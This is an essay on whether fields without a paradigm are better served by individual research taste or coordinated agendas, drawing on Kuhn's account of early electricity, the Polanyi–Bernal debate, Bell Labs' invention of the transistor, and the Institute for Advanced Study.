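# Individual Research Taste and Coordinated Research Agendas in Fields Without a Paradigm

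## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In a preparadigmatic field, researchers do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards for what counts as a good problem or a good solution. The study of electricity was in that state around 1740. Physicists today may disagree about a measurement of the electron's charge, but they agree on what charge is, which instruments can detect it and roughly what would settle the disagreement. Parts of the social sciences may still be preparadigmatic, and some people would add AI alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

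There are two obvious ways to organise work in such a field. One is to find able people and let each choose a problem. The other is to have somebody draw up a coordinated agenda, which is a set of questions or goals for a group whose members fit their work to it. Scientists have argued about which is better since at least the 1930s. They have often misunderstood each other, partly because "freedom" and "planning" each cover several arrangements, and partly because there are different kinds of ignorance.

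### Electricity before Franklin

The idea of a field without a paradigm comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" to mean a past achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation of its further work. The achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches, and it also has to leave them problems to solve.

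Kuhn's best-known example of a field before it has a paradigm is electrical research in the early eighteenth century. Nearly every important experimenter had his own theory, though most read each other's work. Some took attraction, and the electricity produced by rubbing, as the basic facts. They treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical bounce and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through bodies, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

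Without an agreed theory of electricity, nobody could tell which facts mattered. The early "histories" of electricity were catalogues of observations, and almost none of them mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. Electrical repulsion caused the bounce, but the compilers thought it was mechanical.

The field came to agree on a theory from the school that treated electricity as a fluid. Several members of this school had the idea of bottling the fluid, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Kuhn doubted that anyone experimenting at random would have found it. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, and that success did more than anything else to win electricians over to his theory, even though it never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.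 Electricians now had some idea which experiments were worth doing. They stopped rebuilding the subject from first principles in every book, and they were confident enough to spend years on special equipment and precise measurement.

This story doesn't clearly support either side. Nobody assigned anyone to build the Leyden jar. If the electricians who thought attraction was fundamental had drawn up an agenda in 1735, they would presumably have left conduction for later, as they did in their own work. But the people who built the jar shared a school's conviction about what electricity was, which guided where they looked. Meanwhile, the rival schools spent a good deal of effort restating their foundations to one another, which was a real drawback.

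Historians have also become more skeptical of Kuhn's version. *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), an article in the history-of-science journal *Endeavour*, treats Franklin's ideas as an important stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution. Kuhn himself acknowledged that such transitions are seldom sudden. The example illustrates disagreement over fundamentals better than it proves that one great achievement ends it.

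### Three kinds of ignorance

In a later chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* (1962), Kuhn wrote that a paradigm gives its users a way to choose problems that they can assume have solutions. He called these problems puzzles. Curing cancer or achieving a lasting peace is far more important than solving most puzzles, but it may not be a puzzle, because it may have no solution. Kuhn compared such problems to a jigsaw with pieces drawn at random from two boxes.

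People with a proper puzzle can still be ignorant of a great deal, and it matters what they don't know. Kuhn's own examples fall into three kinds.

*Ignorance of the outcome* means not knowing whether a known method will work. For example, eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to calculate the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. They knew what to do but not whether it would succeed, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation. In 1750, one of these scientists found how to make the existing laws fit the moon's motion.

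*Ignorance of the method* means knowing what to find out but not how. Newton's theory implied that a single constant fixes the strength of gravity between any two masses, so the question was clear. But nobody had an apparatus that could measure the constant until Henry Cavendish's experiment in the 1790s, about a century after the *Principia*.

Before Franklin, electricians faced *ignorance of the question*. They disagreed about whether they needed to explain attraction, repulsion or conduction, and so about what an explanation would have to do.

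Doubts about the outcome, the method and the question call for different kinds of management. If only the outcome is in doubt, a manager can set a test and a date, and stop the work if it fails the test. If the method is in doubt, the manager can fund several methods at once and compare them, because everyone agrees on what success would look like. If the question is in doubt, both tools are much less useful, because a milestone measures progress towards somebody's guess at the question. Coordination can't then consist of holding people to a target, but it might still help. Someone could buy an instrument that every school of thought needs, or get the schools to say what result would change their minds.

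Researchers can also easily misjudge which situation they are in. Before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, experimenters measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. On Kuhn's account they were measuring the wrong thing, though their failure looks like a problem of method. Coulomb built his apparatus to find the force between point charges because electricians had by then come to think that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. Anyone who reads about a famous laboratory decades later has the opposite difficulty, because the right question now seems obvious and it takes effort to work out whether it was obvious to the people who chose it.

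### Research taste, and whose taste decides

Research taste is a researcher's ability to judge, before the evidence is in, which problems and approaches will prove worth the effort. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described it well, though not under that name, in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He held that a good scientist picks a problem neither too hard nor too easy for his own abilities, and judges its importance mainly by standards the whole profession shares: plausibility, scientific value, and originality.

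Polanyi illustrated those standards with a case from 1947, when Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire passed on energies of up to a hundred electron volts. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiment, yet none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. As far as Polanyi could tell, they missed nothing by ignoring it.

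That shrug was reasonable because physicists based it on a great deal of settled knowledge. In a preparadigmatic field, the same shrug might be good judgement or one school's prejudice, and there is no wider consensus to appeal to. So researchers in such a field rely more on taste, and outsiders are less able to tell who has it.

Someone who designs a research programme and picks its projects also exercises taste, as does an autonomous researcher, who chooses both problem and approach without assignment by a manager or funder. The question "Autonomous or coordinated?" therefore combines two choices that *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) separates: who originates the idea, and who controls the work once it has begun. The paper's examples give a grid with four cells.

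| | Researcher originates the idea | Funder sets the mission |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher controls the work** | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Gates Foundation |
| **Funder's staff help control the work** | Venture capital | DARPA and ARPA-E |

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds selected biomedical scientists and lets them change direction as they like. The Gates Foundation asks for proposals in an area it has chosen, then leaves the researchers to explore. A venture capitalist waits for somebody else's idea but gets deeply involved in carrying it out. DARPA and ARPA-E, American government agencies for defence and energy research, create programmes around a mission and keep managing the projects after funding them. These are mission-directed programmes, meaning coordinated agendas with a practical goal and someone who has the authority to move money and people towards it.

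Most arguments about scientific freedom compare the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with DARPA and leave out the other two cells. Because the two institutions differ on both choices, comparing them can't show which choice made the difference.

The columns are a matter of degree, too. In *ARPA*, a set of slides that uses the same grid, Fuchs describes DARPA's programme managers as the node to which ideas flow rather than the people who have them. A funder can choose the mission while researchers supply nearly every idea about how to accomplish it. The grid also includes only a funder and a researcher. It leaves out researchers who coordinate with each other without anyone in charge, the arrangement Polanyi wanted to defend.

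### Bernal and Polanyi

His opponent was J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, whose book *The Social Function of Science* came out in 1939. *Science or Society?* (Tyabji, 1999) quotes its preface, in which Bernal wrote that the First World War and then the economic crisis had shown that people could use science for destruction and waste as easily as for progress. A 1939 review of the book picked out two of his practical complaints, that universities and institutes did not coordinate their research and that the balance between subjects was poor, with too little money for biology. The Spectator (1949) summed up his position as the belief that modern research can be free and efficient only if it is to some degree planned, centrally but democratically.

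Bernal wanted less control over scientists than this may suggest. *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1938), an essay that preceded the book, looked forward to conscious control of the whole of social life, but it describes scientists as willing collaborators among whom "Not orders, but advice, determine action." He seems mainly to have wanted society to choose the ends of research, and much less to have wanted anyone to supervise work in the laboratory.

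Polanyi thought even this was impossible. He had visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and, according to Fehér in *Science and Liberalism*, came back appalled by its attempts to direct research. He later cited the Lysenko affair, in which state direction corrupted Soviet genetics, as an example of how much damage this could do. Other opponents of planning in Britain had their own organisation from 1940, the Society for Freedom in Science (1953), which asked every new member to assent formally to five propositions.

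Polanyi's main argument compares science to a team trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of the pieces in any one share will fit together. If each helper gets a full duplicate set, the team will do little better than its best member. The helpers become much faster only when they all work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, because each piece that one of them places shows the others what they can try next. If a single person directs them, the team can do no more than that person can think of. In science, published results take the place of the visible puzzle. He concluded that scientists who choose their own problems and adjust to what others have found are already coordinated, and that central direction would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

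Polanyi supported this with an example from January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have chosen Einstein's problem for its usefulness, but not a reason to think that the people who built the bomb needed less direction. Polanyi said he was leaving industrial and government laboratories out of his argument.

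The other episode, an attempt at planning, began in 1945, when the University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that British universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi objected but sat on the chemistry committee anyway. The lists were vague, and Sir Charles Darwin, the physicist who had signed the original request, called the reports "rather disappointing". One recommendation was for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi held the chair of physical chemistry, ever brought it to his notice. He treated the affair as close to proof that a central authority can't improve on spontaneous growth. The evidence is much too weak for that conclusion, because the committees could only recommend and the account comes from Polanyi, who had opposed the exercise from the start.

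Fehér found a gap in the jigsaw argument too. It shows at most that direction is unnecessary, and only if the pieces fit together. To argue that direction does harm, Polanyi relied on a separate comparison between science and a living organism that outside interference can easily destroy. Fehér also mentions the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that military and commercial problems contributed even to Newton's theory of gravitation. So outside needs can help pure science, at least when no planner imposes them.

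The assumption about the pieces matters most in a preparadigmatic field. Kuhn's jigsaw from two boxes is a fair picture of such a field, where seeing each other doesn't help the helpers much because they disagree about what counts as a fit. Polanyi came close to conceding this. He wrote that research stagnates in places without a strong shared scientific opinion, and his system depends on such an opinion to sort good work from bad, so his case is strongest for mature sciences.

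None of this helps the planner's case, because the planner hasn't seen the picture on the box either. A Polanyian could reply that one person's wrong guess about the picture does far more damage when everybody has to follow it. A follower of Bernal could answer that helpers left to themselves may go on assembling separate puzzles for fifty years. Both replies are plausible, and the jigsaw analogy can't settle which is right.

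### Why famous successes are poor evidence

Breakthroughs are so rare that it is hard to learn how to run research by studying the places that did great things. This is the worst of several problems with that approach. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a single success can justify many failures, and that nobody can measure how often one-in-a-thousand ideas turn up within the time politicians have to decide on a programme's future.

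Breakthroughs can be too rare to show which of two laboratories is better. Suppose one laboratory runs 200 projects, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakthrough. It has about an 82% chance of having none (0.999^200). A second laboratory that runs as many projects, with twice the chance of a breakthrough on each, still has a 67% chance of having none. More than half the time, neither laboratory will have a breakthrough, and an observer won't be able to tell from the results which is better.

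Among a hundred identical laboratories with a success rate of one in a thousand, about eighteen will have at least one breakthrough, and one or two will have more than one. People will write books and anniversary volumes about those laboratories. Readers who study their seating plans and their directors' habits will find things the lucky laboratories had in common, but all hundred laboratories had the same things in common, so these can't explain why some succeeded and others didn't.

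Polanyi's own reasoning has this problem. To show that universities should hire the most eminent person available, he listed four distinguished physicists who held the Manchester chair in succession, Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett. But he did not count the universities that followed the same rule and hired someone now forgotten.

Differences in talent and money also make it hard to isolate the effect of an institution's structure. Institutions that offer freedom usually offer it to people who have already done excellent work and might have continued to do so under almost any arrangement. A directed programme in an emergency may get far more money than ordinary research ever does. Both differ from their rivals in nearly every respect, including structure. The best evidence would come from similar researchers working with similar budgets under different rules, but it is scarce. For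 a single famous institution, we can usually learn at most who chose the question, how well people understood it at the time, and what happened to the money and staff when an approach failed.

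## Bell Labs and the invention of the transistor

Bell Telephone Laboratories did research and development for the Bell System, which supplied most American telephone service as a regulated monopoly until 1984. In late 1947 two of its physicists made the first transistor. People have used the story ever since to argue for giving scientists freedom, and also for missions, strong directors and large organisations. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, one can cite Bell Labs in support of virtually any view of how to run research.

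In *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), RAND economist Richard Nelson tried to work out who had made which decisions in the transistor project. He used published histories, laboratory records, letters, and conversations with Bell's scientists and managers. His account is detailed, but it covers only one project and relies heavily on people who had reason to be proud of it.

### A failed amplifier and an unexpected one

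Semiconductors, such as germanium and silicon, conduct electricity less well than metals. Engineers had long used them as rectifiers, which pass current more easily in one direction than the other. Vacuum tubes also rectify, and a tube with a wire grid inside can amplify a signal. By the late 1930s many scientists reasoned by analogy that a semiconductor should be able to amplify too. Some suggested putting a grid inside the semiconductor, but this was very hard because the layer where rectification happens is so thin.

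In 1931 the physicist A. H. Wilson published a quantum-mechanical model of semiconductors that contained most of the theory people would later need. Semiconductors carry current through electrons, which are negative, and through "holes", which behave like positive charges. Electrons are the majority in an n-type crystal and holes in a p-type crystal, but each crystal also contains a few carriers of the other sort, called minority carriers. Physicists in the field knew about minority carriers, or could have worked out that they existed, but paid them almost no attention.

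In the summer of 1945 William Shockley, a theorist returning from war work, urged Bell Labs to do more solid-state physics. Mervin Kelly, the director of research, agreed, and Bell formed a group under Shockley and S. O. Morgan. The group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for twenty to thirty scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. The semiconductor researchers included the experimenters Walter Brattain and Gerald Pearson and the theorist John Bardeen, along with a physical chemist and a circuit expert. Nelson estimated that about thirteen people, some from outside the group, played a major part in the work at one time or another.

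In this version the initiative came from Shockley. Invention & Technology gives more credit to Kelly, who had hoped before the war that semiconductor switches would replace the costly relays in telephone exchanges. As early as 1938 he had let a few physicists, including Shockley, choose their own problems within the semiconductor field, and in 1945 he reorganised the department because he expected competition from other laboratories. The accounts are compatible. Kelly chose the field, at least partly because Shockley pressed him to, and let the scientists choose their problems within it.

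In its early reports, the group described its purpose as advancing knowledge about semiconductors, and mentioned devices only as examples of what might follow. (Nelson isn't quite consistent about whether an amplifier was among the examples.) Managers liked the project because it could lead to many useful things, including better rectifiers. Several of the scientists didn't much care about applications. Shockley wanted both a good theory and an amplifier, and much of the work went in that direction because of him. Nelson couldn't tell how much of this was due to Shockley's authority and how much to his ability to interest other people.

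Shockley had given up on the grid by then. He now planned to apply an electric field without touching the semiconductor, to change the number of electrons free to move inside it and therefore the current. He calculated that this would amplify a signal. When the group tried it in 1946 and 1947, the effect was sometimes in the wrong direction, and otherwise it was about a thousandth of the predicted size.

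Bardeen suggested that the electrons responding to the field were stuck at the surface, in what he called surface states, and so couldn't carry current. Others, including Shockley, had already proposed that such states might exist, but nobody had realised how much they mattered in semiconductors. The group began testing Bardeen's theory and looking for a way to neutralise the surface states. Bardeen and Brattain found the amplifier's failure very exciting as a physics problem, regardless of its consequences for telephones.

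In one experiment they put two contacts close together on a germanium crystal. When they connected a battery to one contact, the current through the other went up. They had an amplifier, but it didn't work on Shockley's principle. Nelson says they had not run the experiment hoping to see this effect. Invention & Technology describes a more deliberate step, in which the team set out to exploit the surface effect instead of fighting it. Nelson conceded that his own account was too neat. In either version, nobody could have planned this experiment in 1945.

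The most natural explanation was that holes were flowing from one contact to the other through n-type germanium, where holes are the minority carriers. The group came to accept this only gradually. Once Shockley saw that minority carriers were important, he designed a different amplifier, the junction transistor, in which electrons cross a thin p-type layer between two n-type regions. He worked out the theory before anybody built the device, and the usual date for a reliable one is 1951. (Shockley's original idea was sound too. Engineers later learned to control the surface states, and nearly all transistors now use the field effect.)

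Bell moved people and money to work on the discovery in stages. The solid-state group's budget did not rise dramatically for a year or so, but its members spent more of their time on semiconductors, and the metallurgists worked harder on growing pure crystals. Early in 1948 Bell created a separate development group under J. A. Morton to improve the device and find uses for it, and by 1950 more people were doing development than research. The research group stayed out of development. Bell's policy was to discourage researchers from taking a device beyond a simple working model, because device work might otherwise have taken up all their time.

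Semiconductor physics already had a paradigm in 1945. Physicists accepted quantum mechanics, had a promising model, and knew exactly what an amplifier was supposed to do, but they lacked a method for building one from a semiconductor. Their position was worse than having several candidate methods and not knowing which would work, because no one had yet thought of the best method.

### Nelson's case for letting scientists choose

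Nelson thought this was a serious problem for central planning. A manager can compare designs only after somebody has thought of them, and nobody clearly saw how to build a transistor using junctions and minority carriers until the surface experiments suggested it. The work also changed direction several times in a few years, and each time people with the right skills had to drop what they were doing and help. An executive who had to approve every move would need to absorb far more information than one person can. Nelson added that a laboratory's success may well depend more on finding good new ideas than on dividing its staff efficiently among the ideas it already has.

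Nelson's other main argument is that researchers at the frontier often have a feel for which line of work is promising before they can explain why. After the work succeeds, they can give a plausible reason for having started it, but at the time they would probably have given a much weaker one. Research taste is therefore hard to centralise, because a director who asks everyone to justify their plans and then backs the best justifications misses some of the best information in the lab.

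This argument is persuasive up to a point, but bad hunches are as hard to put into words as good ones. Nelson wrote that one mark of good scientists is that their hunches prove right, which doesn't help a director who has to decide whom to trust before the results come in. The argument supports choosing people very carefully and then leaving them alone for a while, but it is a much weaker case for giving that freedom to someone with no track record.

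Nelson also thought that free scientists would mostly abandon failing projects without being told to. Their curiosity, reputations and futures at the laboratory all give them reasons to move to more promising work, much as entrepreneurs leave a declining industry. He admitted that the comparison is loose, because entrepreneurs have prices to guide them and scientists have nothing so clear. Scientists who keep switching also lose the use of skills they have built up, and a colleague who stays with an unpromising project sometimes turns out to have been right.

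Freedom also made recruiting easier. Bell's salaries were not particularly high for industry, but many scientists who would have refused to work at any other industrial laboratory were willing to work there.

The argument holds only if the scientists' aims roughly match the organisation's and each scientist knows more about the available options than the managers do. Nelson thought the scientists' advantage usually disappears when many people's work is closely interdependent, because each decision should then take account of what everybody else is doing, and only someone at the centre knows that. The semiconductor group was small enough for each member to know what the others were doing. The company also needs a wide range of products, because otherwise it can't expect to have a use for whatever its scientists happen to discover. Nelson thought many firms shouldn't pay for basic research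 at all.

Nelson put great weight on informal help between colleagues but admitted that he had found few specific examples of it. Managers had also brought the researchers together in one group, and Shockley then drew them towards amplifiers, so their work was more concentrated than it would have been if Bell had left them scattered. Nelson thought this had worked well, though a more varied approach might do better in many other cases. He also thought that work by a group at Purdue University might have led to the transistor, so Bell's arrangements may have hastened the invention without being necessary for it.

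### How Bell limited the choice

James Fisk, the president of Bell Labs when Nelson wrote, said that perhaps a hundred in a thousand scientific problems are interesting, but only one or two are "truly rewarding" to both science and Bell. He wanted an atmosphere in which individual scientists would almost automatically take responsibility for picking those one or two. Bell encouraged this in several ways.

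Hiring was managers' most powerful way to steer research. Nelson found that Bell Labs had no geneticists, few organic chemists and no nuclear physics group. Physicists who are free to choose their own problems will usually choose problems in physics, so managers could determine the field of research through hiring and then interfere very little. As semiconductors came to look more promising, Shockley's requests for more staff carried more weight.

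Scientists sometimes moved into new fields after Bell hired them. Managers tried not to forbid this, partly because the best way to find out whether a field is promising is to do some work in it. If colleagues became interested, Bell might bring in more people. If not, someone would eventually ask the scientist to return to their old field or leave Bell. There was no agreed time limit, but senior scientists got longer than new ones.

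In 1932, while tracing the static on transatlantic radio calls, Karl Jansky discovered that some of it came from interstellar space, and so founded radio astronomy. Invention & Technology says that management barred him from any further research on it. Nelson says only that Bell had asked even top-flight people like Jansky to change their line of research. A few years earlier, the physicist Clinton Davisson had to persuade his managers to let him study electron waves, the work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1937. Jansky's discovery was very good science that Bell had no use for, which makes it a counterexample to Fisk's frequent claim that good science and science relevant to Bell's business were the same thing.

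Bell also had ways of bringing problems to researchers, which Eric Gilliam describes in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, drawing on oral histories and Jon Gertner's history of the laboratories. Researchers were not supposed to refuse a request for help from another researcher or from the applied staff, and these consultations often gave them ideas for new projects. About a tenth of the employees were systems engineers, who followed the research and knew what was going wrong in the telephone network, what repairs cost and which parts wore out. They took problems to the researchers and looked for uses for what the researchers found.

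Gilliam's example is a plastic covering for telephone cables. By one executive's account, it saved the company more than Bell Labs' entire research budget for the decade in which its chemists developed it. The problem it solved could easily have gone unnoticed in a maintenance budget. Gilliam presents it as the kind of problem systems engineers were there to spot, though he doesn't show that one of them did. He is also arguing that new research organisations should hire systems engineers, but his description fits that of Nelson, who noticed that the researchers shared a building with the development and systems engineers and learned a good deal from them informally.

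Some researchers wanted more direction than they got. When John Pierce arrived in 1936, his superiors told him to do research on vacuum tubes and otherwise left him to himself, which he later called "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He found problems to work on by talking to people who needed better tubes, first for amplifiers and then for radar. He thought that for every person who needed more freedom, ten needed more help finding their way. Pierce later moved to the California Institute of Technology, where he complained that nobody could tell a professor what to do, but nobody deeply cared what the professor was doing either.

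### Shannon's later years and Hamming's question

The popular picture of Bell Labs owes a lot to stories about Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, riding a unicycle down the corridors and building machines to play chess. Gilliam points out that most of these stories date from after information theory had made Shannon famous, when managers let him do whatever he wanted. Before that, he had worked on aiming guns, on cryptography and on carrying telephone calls more efficiently, and colleagues often asked him for help with practical problems. When he left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956, he wrote to his supervisor that his freedom had always seemed "something of a special favor". Gilliam also thinks Shannon achieved little with this freedom compared with his earlier work, which may be right, though the earlier work is a standard few people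 could meet.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, said in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that fame makes it hard to work on the small problems that grow into big ones. He thought this had happened to Shannon, and he accused the Institute for Advanced Study of doing similar damage.

The talk is better known for its advice on choosing problems. Hamming used to eat lunch with the chemists, and one day asked them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important or likely to lead to anything important. After that he had to find other people to eat with. Months later, one of the chemists told him that the question had bothered him all summer and that, although he hadn't changed his research, he had found it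 worthwhile to think about. That chemist soon became head of his department, and Hamming said he never heard the others mentioned again.

Hamming called a problem important only if its answer would be valuable and someone had a reasonable way to attack it. He excluded time travel and antigravity because nobody knew how to approach them. He said that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see how to make progress on one. He set aside Friday afternoons to think about where his field was going. He also recommended leaving the office door open. People who closed it got more done in the short run, but in his experience they tended to end up working on slightly the wrong things.

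This advice comes from one man's experience, and he remembered the chemist who did well. But it explains how someone could use the freedom Bell offered without drifting or waiting for instructions. It is harder to follow in a field without a paradigm, where people may disagree about whether anyone has a reasonable way to attack a problem.

### Autonomy in other companies

Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico (2020), in *Managing autonomy in industrial Research and Development*, studied many companies to learn why firms give some researchers more autonomy than others. An earlier version, in Khashabi's thesis, *Essays on Economics of Innovation* (2015), used a survey of inventors in Europe, the United States, Japan and Israel who had European patents dating from 2003 to 2005. About 18 percent of those invited replied, and the main analysis covers roughly 9,000 who worked for private companies.

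The inventors rated their freedom to select tasks, divide their time and set their hours. They also rated how well they and the project suited each other. Only the 3,000 or so who had changed employers could answer the question about how useful their earlier experience was in the new organisation. Other questions covered whether the company had the right equipment and resources for the invention.

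The relationship was U-shaped. Inventors had a lot of autonomy when the fit was poor or good, and less when it was middling. On the question about earlier experience, autonomy was lowest at about 2.8 on a scale from one to five. The proposed explanation is that companies give autonomy for two reasons. Researchers who suit a project make better decisions about it than their managers would, so letting them decide is efficient. Researchers who suit it badly have little enthusiasm for it, and freedom is a way to motivate them. The published paper calls the pattern "suggestive evidence" for both reasons, which is fair, since the survey can't measure them separately.

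So a company may give researchers freedom without believing that they know best. The study does not show whether the freedom worked, and everyone in the sample had already gotten a patent. Another chapter of Khashabi's thesis comes closer to showing this, finding that projects with more autonomy produced patents of greater scientific value, but no higher and sometimes lower commercial value. If that holds generally, Fisk was too optimistic about how closely good science and useful science go together, and Bell had good reason to limit its scientists' choices.

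These measures mix freedom to choose a problem with freedom to choose how to solve it. Yang, Criscuolo and Sharapov (2025) separated the two in *Autonomous inventions, problem formulation, and inventive outcomes*, using research teams' descriptions of the problems behind their inventions at one firm. Teams described problems they had found themselves more simply than problems their managers had assigned, and inventions with simpler problem descriptions tended to be less creative. This is some evidence against letting teams choose their problems, but managers may have assigned more complicated problems to begin with.

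### What the monopoly paid for

The research that made Bell Labs famous was a small part of its work. Noll (2015), a former employee, writes in *Memories*, his history of the laboratories, that research accounted for about 6 percent of the staff and 12 percent of the budget. In the mid-1960s it cost about 0.3 percent of the Bell System's revenue. Most of the other employees developed equipment and systems. Noll credits the monopoly with giving researchers the freedom to take on long-term work. The company had a steady income, a network so large that even a small technical improvement could save a great deal of money, and no rival telephone company ready to copy the results.

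The government broke up the Bell System in 1984. A few years later, Noll found that research and development had kept its funding and staff, but he worried about the future. In 1996 AT&T, the Bell System's former parent company, moved Bell Labs into Lucent, a new equipment company.

Many companies that had no monopoly also cut back on research. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, report that research's share of American business spending on research and development fell from about 30 percent in 1985 to under 20 percent in 2015. From 1980 to 2006, listed companies that did research and development published about 20 percent fewer scientific papers per firm each decade. In 2016 DuPont closed its central laboratory, which in the 1960s had published more in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined.

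Arora and colleagues explain the decline of corporate laboratories mostly by what a company can gain from research. Competition had become stronger, technologies went out of date sooner, and investors were less patient. Research takes years and has few milestones that a non-expert can understand, so it needs protection from the rest of the business, but a well-protected laboratory can lose touch with the company. Managers remembered Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, which built the first personal computer with a graphical interface. Xerox earned a lot from the laboratory's laser printer, but other firms profited from much of its other work. Large companies could also buy ideas from universities and start-ups. Arora and colleagues found no sign that science had become less useful to inventors. They think universities and small firms have only partly replaced the corporate laboratories, which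 could apply many disciplines to one practical problem.

Parts of Bell's system are easy to copy. A small institute can put people from different disciplines in one building, expect them to help each other, and employ systems engineers to find out what the users of its research need. Gilliam suggests at least one systems engineer for every ten or so basic researchers. Bell's patience is harder to copy. The semiconductor group worked for about two years without pressure for practical results, and Nelson doubted that a small company could afford that. He thought the main alternative to a large industrial laboratory was a university with strong science departments and some scientists interested in devices.

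The limits Bell placed on its researchers may be the hardest part of its approach to copy in a field without a paradigm. Bell's managers could choose a field and leave the rest to the scientists because they knew telephone networks needed better amplifiers and switches, and because physicists agreed on enough theory to recognise a good solid-state physicist. In 1735, the director of an electrical laboratory would have had to decide whether to hire anyone who studied conduction, and the leading electricians would have given conflicting advice.

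## The Institute for Advanced Study and university mathematics

Bell Labs gave its scientists freedom within limits that suited a telephone company, but the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, had no product to improve and set almost no limits. Private donors founded the Institute in 1930. It became a refuge for scholars fleeing the Nazis, including Albert Einstein and the logician Kurt Gödel (Der Standard, 2017).

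Abraham Flexner, an educational reformer, designed the Institute and was its first director. Professors held permanent, well-paid posts with no required teaching, and nobody assigned them problems. Flexner also meant to spare them faculty meetings, committees and the supervision of students. Public Discourse (2017) quotes him as promising one potential recruit "no duties—only opportunities". Few institutions have gone further in funding people rather than projects, which means supporting chosen researchers for years without tying the money to a specified plan.

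### Flexner's case for useless knowledge

In 1939, his last year as director, Flexner defended the idea in "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge", an essay for Harper's Magazine. He recalled George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, telling him that the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi was the most useful scientist in the world. Flexner replied that the credit for radio belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected them. Neither had cared about practical uses, he argued, and after their work somebody was bound to invent radio. The essay also describes how Paul Ehrlich's professor let the young Ehrlich spend his time staining tissue with dyes. Ehrlich's methods later helped doctors identify different kinds of bacteria and blood cells.

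Flexner concluded that the people who pay for research can't predict which work will be useful, so they should support curious people without asking whether their work will be. Backreaction's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he accepted that this would free "some harmless cranks" and waste "some precious dollars". He also wanted to abolish the word "use", because he thought a free mind was worth having whether or not anything practical came of it.

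Flexner picked his examples from the successes, a common fault in such arguments. Hertz found his waves while teaching at the technical college in Karlsruhe, Maxwell was a professor at King's College London when he presented his theory, and Ehrlich was a student. These cases are decent evidence that research with no practical aim can be useful. But they can't show that the other half of Flexner's design, freedom from other duties, helps, because none of the three men had that freedom.

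Flexner chose mathematics as the Institute's first subject, partly because mathematicians needed little more than books, blackboards and a few rooms, and partly because they agreed more than other scholars about who the best people were. An institution that picks people and then leaves them alone depends heavily on that agreement. When Flexner added a school of economics and politics, his appointments there angered the other professors and helped end his directorship.

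The Institute's official history, quoted in The Well-Read Naturalist, counts among its affiliates 33 Nobel laureates and 41 of the 56 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. But the affiliates include visitors, and the Institute mostly invites people who have already done outstanding work, so the figures are weak evidence that it helps them.

### Von Neumann's computer

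John von Neumann, one of the Institute's first professors, had made his name in pure mathematics and quantum theory. During the war he worked on explosions, whose equations nobody could solve by hand, and in 1945 he decided on his own initiative to build an electronic computer at the Institute. The goal was fairly clear, because engineers in Philadelphia were finishing ENIAC, an electronic calculator, and von Neumann had already described how a machine could keep its program in its memory. He mainly lacked a method for building it. For instance, the memory tube that RCA had promised came late, and his engineers had to store data as spots of charge on ordinary cathode-ray tubes.

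Many of von Neumann's colleagues at the Institute disliked his computer project. George Dyson's history of the project, *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), describes professors who thought engineers and soldering irons had no place there, while Einstein worried about military money. Von Neumann won because the director supported him, other institutions were eager to hire him, and outsiders, chiefly the Army, the Navy and later the Atomic Energy Commission, were willing to pay most of the cost. The engineers began in the basement of the main hall and later moved to a separate building away from the professors' offices.

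The machine was working by 1951, when it ran a long calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The meteorologist Jule Charney and his group used it to develop weather forecasting by computer. The team sent its designs to anyone who wanted them, and laboratories in several countries built their own versions.

Von Neumann left for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955 and died in 1957. The Institute passed the computer to Princeton University, whose staff switched it off for good in 1958. Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute and George Dyson's father, later blamed this on snobbery among the mathematicians. The Institute had no professor of theoretical computer science until 1999.

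So a professor could start almost anything, even something most of his colleagues thought unsuitable. But this freedom was personal, and his colleagues were free to let the project end by not hiring a successor. The people working under von Neumann had never had much of this freedom, since they had to finish the sort of machine he had chosen.

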